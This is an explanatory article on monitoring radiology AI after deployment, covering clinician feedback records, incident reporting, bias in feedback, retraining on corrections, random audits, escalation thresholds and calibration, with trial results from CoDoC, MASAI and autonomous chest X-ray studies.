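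A session at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 covered what should happen after a radiologist rejects an AI finding. Carey, in *ECR*, reports that some in the audience feared their disagreement with the AI could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and regulatory consultant, said busy colleagues won't search a manual for an email address to report one case. He argued that vendors should let radiologists raise an issue without leaving their normal reading software. Attendees also heard about a pilot project to build a rejection protocol into the PACS. Sergey Morozov, one of the speakers, stressed that someone has to check the rejected findings.

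Harvey said published data make radiology AI look "incredibly safe", but that its users may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports. He gave no data for that estimate and considers many of the discrepancies harmless. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports a higher figure from a Moscow project, in which 33 users gave 8,406 feedback responses and disagreed with the AI in 20.8% of them. This isn't an error rate, because the radiologist may have been wrong in some cases. The percentage is also too high if users responded more often when they disagreed.

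### What a feedback record should contain

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists asked for a quick way to mark an AI error, show its location and add a comment. They were especially annoyed by chest X-ray tools that repeatedly mistake nipple shadows or heart monitor wires for disease. The AI experts in the study wanted more detailed feedback than radiologists have time to write. Software can resolve much of this conflict by filling in the technical fields automatically. The record below is an invented example.

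| Field | Example | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Chest X-ray from a portable machine, with its identifier | Software |
| Model and version | Pneumothorax detector 3.2, threshold 0.50 | Software |
| AI output | Right pneumothorax, score 0.91 | Software |
| Clinician's judgement | Right pneumothorax, chest drain already in place | Radiologist |
| Type of disagreement | Correct finding, no benefit to the patient | Radiologist |
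| Harm or near miss | No harm to this patient, but another urgent X-ray waited 12 minutes | Radiologist |
| Later reference standard | CT the next day confirmed the pneumothorax | AI team |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a similar record for incidents. They would add the tool's intended use, its stated uncertainty, the patient's subgroup and, where possible, the number of times the hospital used the tool, which would let the hospital calculate an incident rate.

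The type of disagreement is the most important field for detecting a wrong objective. The alert in the table was correct, but the doctors had already treated the collapsed lung. If the form had only a "reject" button, the maker might count this alert as a false positive, and if it had only an "agree" button, the alert would count as a success. The form therefore needs separate options for incorrect findings and correct findings that didn't help. One correct but unhelpful alert proves little, but if such alerts make up a third of the total, the hospital has good reason to audit the tool's objective.

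Some failures produce no AI result to accept or reject. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a child has a brain bleed. The triage tool doesn't analyse children's scans, so it doesn't move this scan up the reading list. The radiographer sees the bleed but says nothing, assuming the tool will flag it, and the report comes several hours late. Staff therefore need to be able to open the feedback form from any scan, including one without an AI result.

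Radiographers should have access to the form too. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* describes a London hospital where a chest X-ray triage tool seemed to work well. The average wait for a CT after an abnormal X-ray fell from about six days to three and a half. But radiographers had to explain suspicious findings to patients and arrange urgent CTs, with no extra resources. When the hospital lost funding for the tool in 2025, the radiographers were relieved. Feedback from radiologists alone could easily have left out this extra work.

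### Following one report

Suppose a radiologist in an English hospital opens a follow-up chest CT. The AI gives a nodule's volume as 310 mm³, up from 200 mm³ three months ago, but the nodule looks the same size on both scans. The radiologist measures it by hand, finds no growth and sends feedback from the workstation.

The Royal College wants each department to name someone responsible for monitoring. That person first checks whether other patients are at risk. The Royal College defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. A false report of growth could have led to a needless biopsy, so the case belongs in the hospital's incident system as well as the AI team's records. If the AI server's log shows a different volume from the one on the screen, IT security needs to know at once, because someone may have altered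 the result.

Since October 2024, UK regulations have required hospitals to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays, CTs and other scans that use ionising radiation, including each product's current version and year of installation. In this case, the team uses the list to look for the root cause and finds an update from two weeks ago. The team can then run the same stored scans through both versions. The Royal College describes an audit of this kind, in which two versions of a nodule tool gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The hospital should stop using the automatic measurements, or go back to the old version, until it knows which version is right.

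The hospital sends the vendor the case, the software version and the error logs, and asks whether other customers have reported the same problem. The vendor may need to recalibrate or retrain the model. Before buying, hospitals can ask how a vendor investigates errors and whether it shares incident reports between customers. The Royal College provides a list of such questions.

The hospital reports the incident to the UK regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card website. The Royal College says it should do this whether or not the vendor is involved. The maker also has a legal duty to monitor the product. Cuocolo and colleagues explain that makers in the EU must report serious incidents and look for trends in less serious ones.

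The Royal College leaves each department to decide how to communicate the outcome of an investigation, but recommends discussing AI errors at learning meetings and using its national registry to find other hospitals with the same tool. The radiologist who reported the problem should also get a direct answer, such as "the update changed how the tool draws the nodule's edge, and we have remeasured 46 patients". One of Chow's interviewees had found that people keep giving feedback if they regularly hear what came of it, and otherwise return to their old routine.

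Investigating an error depends on good records. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That's too short for a missed cancer that is discovered a year later, so hospitals should keep them longer.

### How feedback can mislead

Clinicians see false alarms more easily than missed cancers. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 scans, raises 200 false alarms and misses 20 cancers. Every false alarm appears on the screen, and radiologists report half of them. They spot only 12 of the missed cancers and report three, perhaps because they correct the rest without thinking about the AI. The maker receives 103 reports, 97% of them about false alarms. If it responds to this honest feedback by raising the threshold, it will be pursuing the wrong objective, because complaints will fall while the tool misses more cancers.

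Clinicians can also be wrong. Harvey suggested looking at trends. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is a sensible starting point, but that one radiologist could be the department's only chest specialist, who rejects findings that everyone else wrongly accepts. They may also disagree more often because they read more difficult scans. Before drawing a conclusion, the hospital should have several people read the same cases.

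A radiologist's agreement with the AI can be just as misleading, because automation bias can lead the radiologist to accept an error. This also limits what a hospital can learn from accept and reject clicks like those at the Mayo Clinic.

Small audits can produce false alarms. The Royal College gives the example of a disagreement rate for pneumothorax that rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which could prompt a review of the cases and closer monitoring. If each audit covers 100 cases, disagreements have risen from three to eight, which chance could easily explain. If each covers 300, a rise from nine to 24 is much harder to attribute to chance. A review is reasonable in either case because it takes little work, but suspending the tool needs stronger evidence unless the errors are dangerous. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends deciding in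 advance which events require a reassessment or suspension.

### Retraining on corrections

González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that makers must update their models with new data as scanners, patients and diseases change. Clinicians' corrections seem well suited to this, since each comes with an image and an expert's answer, but using them without checking could make the next version worse.

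In the example above, the corrections are 100 scans labelled normal and three labelled cancer. A model retrained mainly on these would probably learn to give lower scores and so miss more cancers. The maker could reduce the imbalance by adding a representative sample of other scans, including those where nobody disagreed.

That sample needs checking too. Radiologists overlooked eight of the 20 cancers that the tool missed, so if the maker uses their final reports as labels, those eight scans will enter the training set as normal. They are likely to show the faintest cancers, which the model most needs to learn to detect. If radiologists come to rely more on the AI, they will overlook more of the cancers it misses, and each new version will be trained on more scans wrongly labelled as normal.

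Rejections of correct but unhelpful findings cause a different error. The maker of the pneumothorax tool might label the patient with the drain "no pneumothorax" to stop the alert. But the lung is still collapsed, and the model could learn to ignore the same signs in an untreated patient. It would be safer to keep the pneumothorax label and suppress the alert when the patient's record shows a drain.

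If nobody checks corrections, an intruder could also poison the training data by submitting false ones, using only a stolen login.

A locked model won't change when a radiologist clicks "reject", so the maker has time to check the corrections before it trains the next version. At least two experts should confirm each correction without knowing who made it, using later scans or a biopsy result where possible. The maker also needs a separate test set with no feedback cases. Otherwise, a model that has learned its users' mistakes could score well because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

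### Random audits and blinded readings

Cuocolo and colleagues recommend that hospitals collect performance data through a system run by dedicated staff, instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it. This advice came from a panel of 14 experts and directly addresses selective reporting, but the panel had no trial showing that it prevents harm.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers tools that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays because adverse event reports are unlikely to be enough. Rechecking a random sample also helps when a radiologist reads every scan. In the example with 10,000 scans, the tool made 220 errors and the maker received 103 reports. If the hospital rechecked 1,000 random scans and found 22 errors, it would estimate a total of 220 and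 conclude that staff report about half. This estimate is rough, since 22 errors in the sample are compatible with a total between about 140 and 330.

Only about two of those 22 errors would be missed cancers, which is too few to show whether the tool misses more than it used to. The hospital can find more by checking a larger share of the scans most likely to contain them. Suppose 700 unflagged scans scored just below the threshold and contain 16 of the 20 missed cancers, while the other 9,000 contain four. Reading half of the first group and 300 of the second would reveal about eight misses. Spreading the same 650 readings evenly over all the unflagged scans would reveal about one. To estimate the total, the hospital counts each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as 30. It can't skip the second group, because a model that gives some cancers very low scores would then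 appear safe. This method requires access to the model's scores, so a hospital should ask for that access before it buys a tool.

The people doing these readings shouldn't see the AI result or the original report. If the second reader disagrees with either, a third reader can decide, and a later scan or biopsy can override all of them.

The Royal College suggests starting an audit before the tool goes live, in "shadow mode", when the AI analyses scans but clinicians can't see its results. Experts then review the cases where the AI and the original report disagree. If they confirm 50 cases of pneumothorax, including four that the report missed and the AI flagged, the AI could have raised detection by 8 percentage points. This is a good way to get labels that the AI hasn't influenced. But as in the Dublin study, the audit doesn't count cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so the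 review should also include a random sample of the scans that both called normal.

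## Trials and reader studies of human escalation

Escalation is meant to catch a tool's errors earlier than random audits, which find them after the patients have gone home. It passes a case from the AI to a human, or from one reader to a more expert one, under a rule that must specify what triggers escalation and who receives the case.

| Trigger | Example | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A scan's cancer score falls just below the alert threshold | The reporting radiologist |
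| Unusual input | Metal from spinal surgery hides part of the lung | The reporting radiologist, without the AI result |
| Disagreement | Two models, or the AI and a radiologist, differ on whether there is a bleed | A more senior radiologist |
| Failed integrity check | A scan's signature no longer matches the file | IT security, and a radiologist who reads the scanner's own copy |
| Patient outside the approved use | A tool approved for adults receives a child's scan | A paediatric radiologist |

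The low-confidence trigger works only if the model's scores are reliable. The other triggers are needed partly because a model can give a confident score to a scan it has no basis for judging.

### Calibration and unfamiliar scans

With $S$ for the score and $Y = 1$ for disease, a calibrated model satisfies

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s.$$

If 60 of 1,000 patients with scores near 2% turn out to have the disease, instead of about 20, the model is overconfident that these scans are normal.

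Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern neural networks are overconfident, and that a method called temperature scaling corrects much of this. The method divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a prediction of 99% into one of 91%. The developer chooses the number that makes the predictions best fit a set of scans with known diagnoses.

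The correction holds only for patients like those in that set. Suppose a model is calibrated in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, and a hospital then uses it in a clinic where 10% do. If diseased and healthy scans look the same in both places, the true odds of disease in the clinic are 11 times the odds implied by the model's score, so a scan with a score of 0.5% has a 5.2% chance of showing disease.

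Unfamiliar images are a harder problem. A model might calculate the log-odds of disease as $2(x - 3)$, where $x$ measures how dense the lungs look. In the training scans, $x$ ranged from 1 to 5, so the predictions ranged from about 2% to 98%. If a badly overexposed X-ray produces an $x$ of −2, the log-odds are −10 and the model gives a 0.005% chance of disease. This is more confident than any prediction it made in training, because the formula extends the same straight line into an untested range. Temperature scaling with a factor of 2 would raise the figure only to 0.7%.

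A low-confidence rule would therefore let the overexposed X-ray through. Detecting it takes a separate check on the image itself.

### When a review is worth its cost

A hospital can calculate which ordinary scans to escalate if their scores are calibrated. The calculation is similar to choosing an alert threshold, but it includes the reader's time and the chance that the reader also misses the disease.

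Suppose a missed disease costs 500 units, a review costs 5, and the reader catches 90% of the diseases that the AI missed. If the AI calls a scan normal and the probability of disease is $p$, leaving the scan alone costs $500p$ on average. Reviewing it costs 5 plus the remaining misses, or $5 + 0.1 \times 500p$. Review is cheaper when

$$0.9 \times 500p > 5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{5}{450} \approx 1.1\%.$$

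An invented example shows how the threshold sets the workload. Of 10,000 scans that the AI called normal, 7,000 have a 0.1% chance of disease, 2,000 have 0.5%, 800 have 2% and 200 have 10%. They contain 53 cases in all.

| Scans sent for review | Number of reviews | Diseases still missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53 | 26,500 |
| Probability above 5% | 200 | 35 | 18,500 |
| Probability above 1.1% | 1,000 | 21 | 15,300 |
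| Probability above 0.3% | 3,000 | 12 | 20,800 |
| All | 10,000 | 5 | 52,650 |

The 1.1% threshold costs the least but still leaves 21 missed diseases. A hospital that finds this unacceptable is implicitly valuing a miss at more than 500 units, and it should change that figure openly. The rule also leaves out the reader's false alarms. If the reader sends 2% of healthy patients for follow-up tests that cost 50 units each, the threshold rises to about 1.3%.

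Researchers sometimes base thresholds on workload rather than harm. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a simulation that set the threshold for a consensus discussion at an AI score of 8.74. The researchers chose that value to produce as many discussions as ordinary double reading did. This keeps the workload manageable, but it doesn't show that the right patients get a discussion.

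### CoDoC and other replays

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a clinician. It learns from past cases, each with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC doesn't need the images or access to the model's parameters, so it can work with a locked model.

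For each model score, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. A setting controls how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Few cancers occur at any one score, so the software smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), in practice CoDoC accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician when it is in between.

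The main test replayed mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The long follow-up partly explains the low sensitivities below, since some cancers may not have been visible at screening.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
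| Two readers, with arbitration if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC's figures in the table come from settings that favoured specificity. Deferring to the first reader required 0.15 human readings per woman. Deferring to two readers cut the clinical workload by 66% compared with double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about a fifth.

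CoDoC appeared to do even better in an American test, where it matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But the test set included only about 30 women with cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 points.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial chest X-ray products. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement with the other two. Deferral helps only if the score separates the cases that the model gets wrong from those that the clinician gets wrong.

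Kelly and colleagues used past British mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's model. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%.

All these replays reuse decisions that radiologists made under the old system. A radiologist who received only the deferred cases would see more cancers and fewer easy scans, and would know that the AI had been unsure. That could change how the radiologist reads, so a trial is needed to measure the effect of changing the workflow.

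### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023).

Transpara, a commercial product, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. The makers had calibrated the software so that each score would go to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% received a 10. At the expected rate, about 1,500 more mammograms would have gone to a second reader.

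Radiologists kept most of their duties, including reading every mammogram and deciding whether to recall the woman. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then turned the marks on, though they could see the risk score throughout. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The 342 mammograms that the software failed to analyse went to standard double reading.

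The figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and from the final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
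|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have more interval cancers. Its rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, was just within that margin. The result is good evidence that halving the number of readings for most exams didn't cause many more missed cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduced missed cancers, because chance could explain the difference.

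AI-supported reading increased sensitivity, finding 76 more cancers at screening, although the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening round might have found many of the other 65, but finding them earlier could still help the women. Some may be overdiagnosed, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers.

Letting radiologists overrule the software prevented many recalls. They were instructed to recall every woman in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655. Recalling the whole group automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the entire AI group.

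MASAI tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from triage and how much from the marks. It also didn't compare thresholds. A hospital that copied the triage but left out the marks, or let inexperienced doctors read alone, would be using a procedure that the trial didn't test.

Other screening studies use the AI to trigger an extra review instead of removing a reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output and a third settled any disagreement. If the readers decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers looked again. This design adds work, but it keeps the AI from influencing the first decision.

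### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by treating mammograms that the AI classed as low risk as normal. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI strategy excluded. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy would have spared radiologists from reading about two-thirds of the mammograms. The strategy found about 15% more cancers than standard reading but recalled nearly 15% more women. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the researchers raised the need for additional quality checks if radiologists stop reading so many scans.

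*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* reviews the case for letting software report normal chest X-rays on its own in the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the studies it cites, software tuned for this purpose detected more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones.

The lower figure comes from Louis Plesner and colleagues, who tested a commercial tool in 2023 on 1,529 chest X-rays from Danish hospitals. The tool correctly classed 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, so it could have correctly reported only 7.8% of all the X-rays without a human. It also classed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one of the 617 with critical findings.

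The 99.1% sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the AI caught, so it doesn't measure how common abnormalities are among the X-rays that humans would stop reading. That group would have contained 130 X-rays, of which 10 (7.7%) were abnormal. Only one of the 10 misses was critical, and the radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities overall. Still, one critical miss among 130 X-rays is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

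In 2024, Plesner and colleagues examined how serious the misses were in a second study. They set another tool to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports. Among 1,231 X-rays with notable findings, the tool made 27 critical misses and the radiologists made 14, so the tool was less safe despite its equal sensitivity. At a stricter setting with 99% sensitivity, the tool recognised 47% of the X-rays without notable findings, or about 18% of all the X-rays.

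The number of X-rays that software can remove depends partly on what counts as normal. Old scars may be unremarkable in an elderly patient but matter in a young one. Patients may also need further tests after a normal X-ray. The UK article gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT. In its proposed workflow, the doctor who ordered the X-ray could ask a radiologist to review it, which makes that doctor responsible for escalation.

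UK law currently rules out autonomous reporting because a human operator must sign the report. Oxipit's product has a European CE mark for this use, but the mark doesn't override that rule.

If the law changed, radiologists would need to audit a random sample of these X-rays. With the costs in the earlier example, leaving them unread is reasonable if fewer than 1.1% contain a disease that matters. An audit of about 270 X-rays with no misses would support a rate below 1.1% with 95% confidence, but supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. These numbers assume that the auditors find every miss, and each important patient group would need its own sample.

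Removing normal X-rays would also leave radiologists with a higher share of difficult cases and give trainees less practice at recognising a normal chest. The article suggests giving both groups some of the normal X-rays anyway.

### A warning about unfamiliar patients

Paragon Health Institute (2026), an American non-profit that favours market-based health policy, has proposed a way to escalate unusual cases before a tool runs. Its Digital Similarity Analysis would compare a patient's information with the data used to train and test the tool. The physician would receive a warning if the patient was an outlier. The physician could then choose not to use the tool, require extra validation of its output, or use the output with less confidence. Makers would adopt the system voluntarily and could keep their training data confidential.

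The proposal addresses a gap, because average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a tool will read scans from a patient unlike anyone in the test set. Paragon's announcement includes no results from clinical use. The main uncertainty is whether unusual patients are the ones whose scans the tool misreads. A patient with a rare implant may have an obvious fracture, while a small cancer can be easy to miss in a typical patient. In the drift experiments by Badea and colleagues, a detector that monitored image features raised alarms for nearly every change, harmful or not. Paragon's system could have the same problem, so before hospitals depend on its warnings, someone should test whether they predict errors.

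Using the output with less confidence also requires physicians to discount advice they have already seen, which experiments on automation bias suggest is difficult.

### How wrong advice affects readers

In the best-known experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the results.

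| Reader experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% |

Readers graded roughly 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers graded most of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The effect in a clinic may be smaller, because the readers had no patient history and their grades had no consequences.

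Newer work suggests that experience can protect readers more fully in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in arteries) on brain scans. Each read 20 cases with and without AI. The table covers the cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Reader experience | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with AI |
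|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The counts imply only three readers in each group, so one unusually independent expert could have changed the results a lot. The task was also easier than catching a false "normal", because a false mark, like a forged nodule, gives the reader a specific place to inspect.

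*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing their minds after seeing an AI result. When they changed a grade, the reasons were fairly evenly split, and one was that they had overlooked something the AI flagged. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital that escalates cases when the reader feels unsure could therefore miss some that need escalation, because agreement from the AI can remove the reader's doubt without adding any evidence.

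Telling readers to be careful may not stop them from relying too much on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray experiments in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### What the reviewer needs

These experiments affect the escalation rule because it is based on the reader catching 90% of the AI's misses. Suppose that seeing the AI's "normal" result reduces this to 20%, a figure used only for illustration, since accuracy on BI-RADS isn't the same as a catch rate. Reviewing a scan with a 2% chance of disease would then save $0.02 \times 0.2 \times 500 = 2$ units on average but cost 5, and the review threshold would rise from 1.1% to 5%.

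Improving reviews makes more sense than doing fewer of them. The reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the AI result, as the first readers did in GEMINI. The reviewer also needs evidence that is independent of the AI result, such as earlier scans, the patient's symptoms or a different type of scan. A second model is a weaker check, because the networks in the ensembled monitoring study often missed the same bleeds.

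An escalation plan has to include time for radiologists to review the scans. If a hospital escalates 60 scans a day and each takes four minutes, the reviews take four hours of a radiologist's day. Without that time, staff will either delay urgent cases or approve the AI's answers quickly. GEMINI timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch, which is a simple way to get a realistic figure.

The reviewer must be able to change the AI's result without asking the vendor or a manager. MASAI's radiologists had this authority and used it for most of the extra-high-risk mammograms. A hospital that counted every disagreement with the AI against the radiologist would discourage the overrides that kept recalls low in the trial.

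### Rare cases, attacks and later changes

Even a trial of more than 100,000 women provides little evidence about rare cases. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on mammograms, isn't especially rare, but MASAI found only 31 cases with AI and 40 without. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, which is consistent with AI-supported reading finding anywhere from about half as many of these cancers as reading without AI to about 23% more. A condition that affects one woman in 50,000 would appear about once in each group.

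MASAI also took place within one regional screening programme, and 16 radiologists at a single unit did the reading. Its results don't transfer easily to a trainee reading emergency scans alone at night.

The MASAI trial didn't include an attack on the scans or the scores. If an intruder changed a score from 10 to 5 in its workflow, one radiologist would read the mammogram instead of two. In an autonomous workflow, the same change could mean that no human looked at the image. A signature check on the AI output would expose the altered score.

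MASAI did not test the effect of later drift, because it used one model of mammography machine and one version of the AI throughout. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography product on the same kind of screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Such a change also affects which women get a second reader, even if it appears to be an improvement. The Grampian upgrade changed recall rates far more without any change to the AI. A hospital that adopts MASAI's procedure therefore has to recheck its escalation threshold after every new version of the AI or the scanner software.
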